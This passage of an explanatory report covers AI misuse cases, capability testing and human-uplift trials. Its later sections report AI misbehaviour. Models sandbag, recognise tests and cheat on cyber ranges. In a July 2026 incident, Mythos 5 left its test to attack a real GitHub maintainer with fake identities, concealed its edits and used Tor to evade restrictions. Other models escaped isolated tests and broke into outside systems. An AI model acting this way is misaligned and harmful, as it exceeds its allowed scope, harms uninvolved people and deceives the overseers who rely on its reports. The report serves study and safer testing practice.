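Google has a different view of misuse because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates security breaches for the companies affected. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines Mandiant's investigations with evidence from Gemini, Google's own model. Mandiant's investigators may find traces of attacks that used another company's model and so would not appear in Gemini's logs.

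### What attackers did

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses the ATT&CK catalogue to classify what 832 accounts had asked Claude to do. Anthropic had banned these accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In 69% of them, people used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, which is a later and more dangerous stage of an attack.

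Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 34% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it leaves out people who did little or hid their activity well.

The score adds the actor's threat, the model's contribution and the impact, whereas the fraud example multiplies to get a probability. Multiplication suits estimating whether an attack will succeed, because one impossible step makes the whole attack fail. Guru and colleagues wanted to identify accounts that deserve attention, and someone who has built working malware deserves it even if no victim is known. A rise in the scores therefore indicates more worrying behaviour, but not necessarily more successful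 attacks.

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives far more detail about far fewer cases. The table shows six of them.

| Case | What Claude did | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Ran much of the phishing, rebuilt malware that security products had caught, sorted stolen data | Set the targets and refined the automated workflows | Targeted more than 20 organisations; took over 300,000 identity records from one agency |
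| French-speaking hacktivist working alone | Helped find flaws, build tools and manage other AI agents | Chose political parties, media and think tanks as targets | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Chinese dating-app studio | Played more than 4,700 fake people | Made video calls and followed users on social media | Chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote news stories in about 20 languages | Set the political slant | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites; few real readers |
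| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Wrote guidance software | Supplied hardware and fired a rocket | The test appears to have failed |
| Bird flu researcher in a country Anthropic does not serve | Helped plan experiments, analyse data and edit text | Designed the research, probably with access to virus samples | A research plan in its early stages |

None of these people used Anthropic's strongest models. The only case in the report that did involve them was one of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. The other cases show what attackers did with weaker models such as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and may be a poor guide to what people could do with a stronger one.

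In a typical threat model, the attacker uses an account that the developer can close, but in several cases attackers have used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Criminals affiliated with the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The victim pays for the usage, and the activity appears under the victim's name. If a thief stole the airline's key, the developer could shut down the airline's assistant because of attacks the airline knew nothing about.

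Other attackers bought access from resellers who run thousands of fake accounts. After Anthropic banned the platform that served the biology researchers, its operator returned within days. The operator also changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. A realistic answer to the access question would now include stolen keys and resellers, and would assume that a ban only delays access.

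### How much the model contributed

Anthropic judges a model's contribution by the speed, scale and depth it adds to an operation. Its judgments are investigators' estimates, since nobody ran the same operation without a model for comparison.

In the dating-app case, the fraudsters' limiting step was live video calls. Claude greatly increased the volume of messages, sending about 2.36 million in two weeks and sustaining conversations with thousands of people at once, but it could not appear on a call. The studio hired people to do that, at a ratio of roughly one real person to three fake ones. The calls convinced users that the app was genuine, which made the volume of messages profitable.

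The same case also shows that a model may have little information about its role in a fraud. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, so the fraud was not visible in any single conversation. In a few conversations where users disclosed serious illness or distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

Engineers in Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small software team, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing. This probably saved them months of work, but software was only one step in the rocket project. The rocket failed, and they were asking Claude why within hours of the launch.

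The bird flu researcher got what Anthropic calls mainly clerical help. Filters on the stronger models had confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which cannot do expert biology. Claude gave more substantive help in other biology cases. A customer of one reseller had Claude draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

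Anthropic's boldest claim, which CyberScoop led with in its coverage of the report, is that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks. The best evidence is the hacktivist case, in which one person built a search engine for tens of millions of leaked personal records and broke into organisations at a pace that used to require a team. Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28).

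Many people in these cases already had relevant skills. A group in Hunan that used Claude around the clock to hunt for unknown software flaws included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. The ShinyHunters affiliates belonged to an established criminal scene, and the weapons engineers had expertise and hardware before they opened an account. The attacks relied on familiar methods such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched devices. The cases are strong evidence that a few capable people can now do the work of many, but much weaker evidence that beginners can perform at an expert's level.

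Autonomy is also a poor measure of harm. In some operations AI agents worked for hours or days with little supervision, but a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Anthropic argues that automation mainly lowers attackers' costs, which makes less valuable targets worth attacking, as with the fraudsters who cut the price of a call from $100 to $10.

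### What threat reports miss

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they are not typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. A student who uses a chatbot to cheat, or a man who uses one to harass a former partner, would probably never appear in such a report, however common these cases are.

Developers also cannot see what an operation does after it leaves their service. OpenAI does not know how much money the Cambodian network stole, although some scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, the network's schemes included romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation. Anyone building a threat model for telephone fraud needs to know which of these schemes brings in the most money, and banks and police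 are more likely than an AI company to have that information.

Some misuse leaves no records for the developer to examine. Anthropic has agreed not to keep records of certain customers' requests, and the biology platform used a service covered by such an agreement to hide its researchers' work. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system runs on a local model, so banning the consultant did not affect it. People who download and alter open-weight models may never appear in a developer's records.

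The cases also over-represent careless attackers. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the addresses and passwords of his own machines. Anthropic notes that stating malicious intent openly often suggests an attacker is not very sophisticated, because a more careful one would make every request look innocent. The Russian buyer who used Claude to get around trade controls sent quotation requests and supplier queries that were each ordinary on their own. Investigators found that buyer but don't know how many others they missed.

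Each company's products and interests affect what it reports. The AI Safety Institute lists sexual images of children and intimate images of real people among the harms that models already cause, but neither is among the seven areas in Anthropic's report. One of the seven is distillation, which harms Anthropic and which it has a commercial reason to publicise. Anthropic also bans some users because of where they are. The researchers in the biology cases were working scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. The company does not assert that any of them meant harm, so counting them all as attempted weapon-makers would be a serious mistake.

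### Which forecasts held up

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers expected more reliable models to attract less skilled attackers. Attackers did start using the models, but there are doubts about how unskilled they are, so the forecast was only partly right. As late as October 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. By May 2026, Google had for the first time found a zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first.

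The Stanford survey was right that models would make tailored propaganda cheap to produce. The French agency rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different readers. But Anthropic put the agency's network in only Category Two on a scale of reach that runs from One to Six, and most of the influence content in Anthropic's report attracted little or no genuine engagement. Models had cut the cost of writing to almost nothing, but that was already the easiest step for propagandists.

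The operations that did reach people had other ways of doing so. The Russian-run effort in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because it had a radio station. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian group that controlled a research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated this operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted. Yet the group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for its superiors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. A forecaster who considered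 only the quality of a model's prose would have expected the French agency to do better than these operations.

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues predicted that the most dangerous attackers would stand out by the software they built around a model to let it carry out many stages of an attack by itself. Their main example, the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code, received the maximum risk score although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The September report fits the prediction, since AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes, and several attackers used frameworks that anyone can download for free. This is a weak test because the same company made the prediction and chose the cases, and some of the cases began before the prediction was published.

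Forecasts about biological weapons are the hardest to check. Anthropic's five cases show that researchers with ties to states will disguise who they are to use American models, but Anthropic does not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. No published case involves a beginner who built a weapon with a model's help. Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected this, because they think the hard steps are in the laboratory. But the record would look the same if filters stopped the beginners, or if such attempts were so rare that a few years of records would probably contain none.

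## Testing what a model can do

Testers can switch off a model's filters and try to get its help with a biological weapon. This shows whether the filters or the model's limited ability stop a beginner from getting such help, which threat reports cannot show.

This kind of capability evaluation estimates the most that a determined user could get from the model if its safeguards failed. Developers need this estimate because safeguards do fail, and a thief with a copy of the weights would face no filters.

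If a model's maximum capability is low enough, that alone can justify releasing it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) shows how to argue that a model is acceptably safe because it cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Under that argument, it matters little whether someone gets past the model's refusals.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety evaluation" differently, to mean a test of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. A model that could write excellent malware but always refused would score high on a capability test and well on a safety test.

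One genuine success in a capability test proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, while a failure shows only that this attempt, with these tools, did not work. Suppose a model completes an attack in one attempt out of ten on average. A tester who makes ten independent attempts has a 35% chance of seeing no success (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), but an attacker who makes 50 has a 99.5% chance of at least one.

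### From question sets to simulated networks

According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a common way to assess models quickly is to ask them hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. A high score shows that a model can state the right facts, but not that it can act on them or that a beginner relying on its answers would notice a mistake. Low scores are useful for screening, since a model that gets the basics wrong will probably fail harder tests too. Open-ended questions are closer to what a real user would ask, but someone has to grade the answers. Testers often use another model to do this, and they have to check its reliability too.

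Isolated tasks require the model to carry out an action, such as exploiting a flaw in a computer system. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model does this to reach a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Grading is easy because the flag is either right or wrong. Failure First, a site that analyses AI failures, collected results from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic published its tests of the model. Anthropic withheld the model from public release in spring 2026. Mythos Preview solved every challenge in the public Cybench collection on the first attempt. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded 84.0% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

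Results like these are good evidence of technical skill, but someone has already chosen the target and made sure the problem has a solution, which nobody does for a real attacker.

A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can combine such skills. The model might have to get into one machine, find a password there, use it on a second machine and continue until it reaches protected data. One of AISI's ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In a second range, built around industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network before it reached the equipment. AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of its ranges.

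An average of 22 steps out of 32 can overstate how close a model is to a successful attack, because the 23rd step may be the bottleneck and an attacker who stops there may gain nothing. A complete run does show that the model can carry out an entire intrusion on a weakly protected network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) warns that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The same model might fail against a company whose staff respond to alarms.

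The most realistic tests give an agent one goal and let it work for hours or days, choosing its own methods. AISI has found that the length of cyber tasks models can finish alone doubles every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports AISI's doubling time as about 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). AISI calls the set of tasks it used narrow, so the trend may not apply to other kinds of work.

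Long tests are also harder to interpret. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transect* that the record of one can fill hundreds of pages. They examined a test in which agents did AI research and produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agents spent their effort on running things and writing up a paper, and showed little sign of sustained work on hypotheses. Someone who saw only the finished paper could easily have credited them with more scientific ability than they had shown.

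Models sometimes pass a test by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, an agent might find the flag in a file that the test's designers left behind by accident, and get full marks without breaking into anything. Real attackers also take shortcuts, so a tester has to decide whether the same shortcut would exist outside the test.

### Biology

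Testers can let a model attack a simulated company, but they cannot let it help someone grow a dangerous virus, so tests of biological ability are mostly done on paper or on a computer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares models with PhD-level experts at writing protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory experiment. It focuses on models released up to October 2025, so its scores predate Mythos Preview and later models.

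In October 2026 AISI published a newer kind of test that checked whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. Some developers allow only approved researchers to use these tools. If an agent can rebuild a tool from the paper that describes it, restricting access to the original protects much less.

A model that writes a good protocol or rebuilds a tool can do the intellectual part of the work. To learn whether a beginner could carry out the rest in a laboratory, researchers must compare people with and without access to a model. Public evidence of what the newest models can do is therefore weaker for biology than for cyberattacks, where a test on a simulated network, called a cyber range, can include nearly every step.

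### How hard the testers try

A model's score depends on how hard testers work to draw out its abilities. They can write better prompts, give the model software tools, let it try again after a mistake or train it on similar tasks. They can also let it work for longer. In recent tests on AISI's cyber ranges, Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget AISI tried.

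Many tests stop an agent early. When AISI raised the limits on how long an agent could run, its measurements of ability changed, and so did its estimate of how fast models were improving. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model honestly and disagree about whether it is dangerous because one let it run longer.

Weak elicitation usually makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a company tests its new model for a week with a small budget, sees no successful attacks and decides that light safeguards will do. After release, thousands of users have months to find better prompts and tools, and some will spend more than the company did, so the light safeguards may not stop them.

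Testers can't try everything, so they have to base their budget on the threat model. Four fraudsters who can't write software will not spend weeks improving an agent, whereas a state might spend millions of dollars. A test with a state's budget could greatly overstate what the fraudsters can do. Estimates of a model's abilities also go out of date. AISI recognised in 2024 that new tools and elicitation methods are reasons to test an existing model again, because they can raise its abilities without changing its weights.

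### When a model recognises a test

Elicitation does not help much if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. A model could have a reason to do this if it recognised a test and expected a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining. AISI has run an exercise comparing ten ways to detect sandbagging.

Models often recognise tests. Failure First, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos Preview showed signs of recognising a test without saying so about 29% of the time. Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described placing an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform, with countermeasures to conceal where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of one human operator and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

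If a model recognizes that it is being tested, its successes still count, because guessing that a network is simulated is not enough to break into it. Recognition casts more doubt on failures and on any test of how a model chooses to behave. An agent can also make the dangerous mistake of treating real people as part of a test.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench shows that the model's ability is at least as high as the test can measure, but not how much higher. A stronger model would get the same score. AISI expects that its undefended ranges will also no longer be enough to tell the most capable models apart.

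A test that stronger models now pass is still somewhat useful, because a weaker model's failure is evidence that it lacks the capability. Once a model passes, its developer can no longer argue that it isn't capable enough to be misused in this way. The developer has to show that the safeguards would hold, which requires testing the model with them switched on.

To find the limit of a model's abilities again, testers need harder tasks that more closely resemble a real attack, with longer runs, live defenders or internet access.

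### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Staff had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Both choices were common practice because they help testers find a model's full ability.

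In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It had researched the project's maintainers, and it created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

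The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the model came close to succeeding and the outcome depended on people's vigilance. Nobody at the institute had asked the model to do this, so it was misbehaviour by the model and not malicious use. Still, it suggests what a criminal might get a model to do by asking, and that the main obstacle was a careful reviewer.

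Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5 (21%). That percentage is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Mythos 5 might initiate unsanctioned actions on its own less often than the figure suggests.

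The activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They had no real-time monitoring of the agents that could have blocked the first attempt.

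AISI gives several causes for the attacks on outsiders. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the intended limits. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had previously been unclear whether models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

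As AISI stresses, the public cannot use these models in this configuration, but Mythos 5 does have users outside the laboratory. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies it to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the classifiers that it builds into Fable 5, a related model that is generally available.

In July, OpenAI disclosed a similar incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to Paubox's *ai safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*, OpenAI was running a cyber test in an isolated environment with some safeguards reduced. Its models found a way to reach the internet and identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the test. AISI had seen cheating inside its tests, but in OpenAI's case the cheating extended to an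 outside company.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An evaluator that relies on reviewing logs afterwards may not learn of an attack for months.

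### Replaying the attack

AISI could not say at first whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with different information to test whether the model had attacked because it believed its targets were invented.

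Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated responses from the internet so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

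After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 additions it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. For some of these models, the result depended on how the researchers worded the question.

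These results make it unlikely that Mythos 5 simply lacked information. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The evidence for motivated reasoning is still indirect, because it relies on what models write about their own reasoning, and the researchers did not have details of how the companies had trained the models.

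To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each model faced a cyber challenge with a stated target and a record of failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
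|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if they were smaller or if an upgrade made it more skilful.

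Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but their output also raised the possibility of a behavioural test far more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the later models had become better behaved or only better at detecting the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain. In 89% of its runs, its output described the tool responses as fake, so it might act differently on the real internet. Its attacks were still outside the limits of its assigned task.

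### Rules of engagement

A penetration tester's written rules of engagement typically list which systems the tester may attack, which methods and hours are acceptable, and whom to call if something goes wrong. A client can give permission only for its own systems. The maintainer on GitHub had not agreed to anything, so a contract between AISI and a model's developer could not have made the maintainer a legitimate target.

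The agents in these incidents had much less guidance. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents in AISI's test what they were forbidden to do online. In Anthropic's four cases, no prompt stated which systems were in scope, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. A human tester with equally vague instructions would still know that breaking into a stranger's computer is a crime, and could lose their career over it.

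Written limits for agents take little effort to write and would probably help, since the "DO NOT ATTACK" section stopped most of the replayed attacks. But three failures in 25 would be unacceptable in a human tester, and an agent may run hundreds of times. Tests therefore also need limits that hold when the agent ignores its instructions. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. It advises them to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, give it few permissions and passwords that expire quickly, and practise shutting a test down.

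AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October 2026 it announced that it was resuming most of its work, having made three changes that AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes:

- Internet access: the institute has tightened its controls. Its staff now have to justify giving an agent access, where previously it was standard in cyber tests.
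- Live monitoring: a system watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Test design: designers assume that a capable model may go beyond its task and limit in advance what it could do. The institute had also promised extra checks that each task is solvable by the intended route.

Cutting off web access may make an agent score below its real ability, since a criminal can search the web in the middle of an attack. Good elicitation should prevent this error. Testers can reduce it by putting copies of common tools and documents inside the range, but they have to guess what an attacker would look for. This is still better than the old arrangement, which put strangers at risk to get a more accurate score.

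Live monitoring may become less dependable. It often uses one model to read another's actions and written reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. A network control that blocks GitHub doesn't depend on anyone being able to follow the agent's reasoning.

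## Measuring how much a model helps an attacker

An agent that breaks into a simulated network shows what a model can do by itself, but much misuse depends on a person, who may ask the wrong question, miss a mistake in the answer or lack the skill to follow good advice. Uplift is how much having the model improves a person's performance at a task. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers care mainly about uplift that creates or amplifies risk, while researchers who study human performance use the word for any measurable gain.

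To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, which makes the groups similar on average. Both groups get the same task, but only one can use the model being tested. Both keep the baseline tools they would have had anyway, such as search engines, textbooks or an older model.

A hacking contest shows why random assignment matters. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. The two kinds of team registered separately, and people who can set up AI agents may be better hackers to begin with, so the results don't show how much of the 27-point gap came from the AI.

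Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. It depends on uplift, but also on how many people try, how much harm each success does, and how well others can defend themselves.

### Ratios, points and attempts

Suppose 2% of people complete a dangerous task with the internet alone and 4% complete it with a model. The model has doubled the success rate, an increase of two percentage points. A rise from 40% to 42% is also two points, but it multiplies the success rate by only 1.05. When the baseline is tiny, a ratio can make a change seem enormous, while the difference in points can make it seem trivial even if thousands of people will try the task or a single success would be a catastrophe.

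The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. With 1,000 attempts a year, raising that chance from 2% to 4% means 40 successes instead of 20. With ten attempts a year, it means 0.4 instead of 0.2, or one success every two and a half years instead of one every five. If the model also leads more people to try, so that ten attempts become 50, the expected number rises from 0.2 to 2. A trial would show only the doubling in the success rate, not this tenfold increase, because it recruits people to make the attempt and so cannot measure how many more would try on their own.

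Some studies report a third measure, the odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of accuracies. It divides one group's odds of being right by another's, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 12 percentage points, which made it roughly 3.4 times as high.

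### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging marginal risk. They designed the steps for open-weight models, but testers can use them for any model. One of their two worked examples is sexual images of real people made without consent:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know or of public figures.
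2. Establish the existing risk. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot built on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe existing defences. A non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images from online platforms, but the software for making them was already widespread.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. People can fine-tune an open model to produce images of one particular person, and others can then use it without any technical skill. This had already harmed real victims.
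5. Ask how easily others can defend against the added risk. The models can run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible. Acting against specially adapted models and against the sharing of images is more promising.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Models already released will remain in use, and the images may move to anonymous or encrypted services.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case, but little in the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models to find flaws, and they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. That judgement is already dated, since Google has now found an exploit that it believes someone developed with AI. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, later readers can see which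 ones to check.

The researchers applied the steps to seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. An incomplete analysis may still be correct, but it does not by itself show that a model has added risk. The steps are also not enough to decide whether to release a model, because they leave out its benefits.

### Early studies of attack planning

Controlled studies provide evidence for the fourth step. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared small groups that used only the internet to plan a biological attack with groups that also had a language model. RAND, which published the study, concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". With only 15 groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also faced refusals from the models.

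OpenAI published a larger study the same month. VentureBeat describes its 100 participants as 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly assigned members of each group to use the internet with or without GPT-4, then gave them written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) calls this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that serious limitations made both studies more useful for designing better research than for settling the question.

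Anthropic's 2025 trial found a clear effect. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that people using Claude Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than people using Google or earlier models. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it called precautionary. With groups this small, one or two unusually able people could shift the average noticeably. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it reviewed,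 so it evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 study.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Three later studies tested novices on biology tasks. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity group SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English or philosophy, alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with or without models. Participants did all the tasks on a computer. The tasks came from eight sets of difficult problems, some of which took up to 13 hours.

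*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial. Active Site, a non-profit, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models with their safety classifiers off. Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

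*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to make bacteria produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

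| Outcome | Without a model | With a model | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based problems, accuracy | about 5% | just over 17% | +12 | 3.4 |
| Active Site, all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| Active Site, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 | 1.25 |
| Los Alamos, success on first attempt | 20% (1 of 5) | 60% (3 of 5) | +40 | 3.0 |

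The first and third rows show similar gains in points but very different ratios, because so many people could grow cells without a model.

The result on the computer-based problems is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

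Active Site's result is far less certain. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It rules out a very large improvement but cannot show that the models had no effect.

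The Los Alamos result could easily be luck. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the model group 26% of the time.

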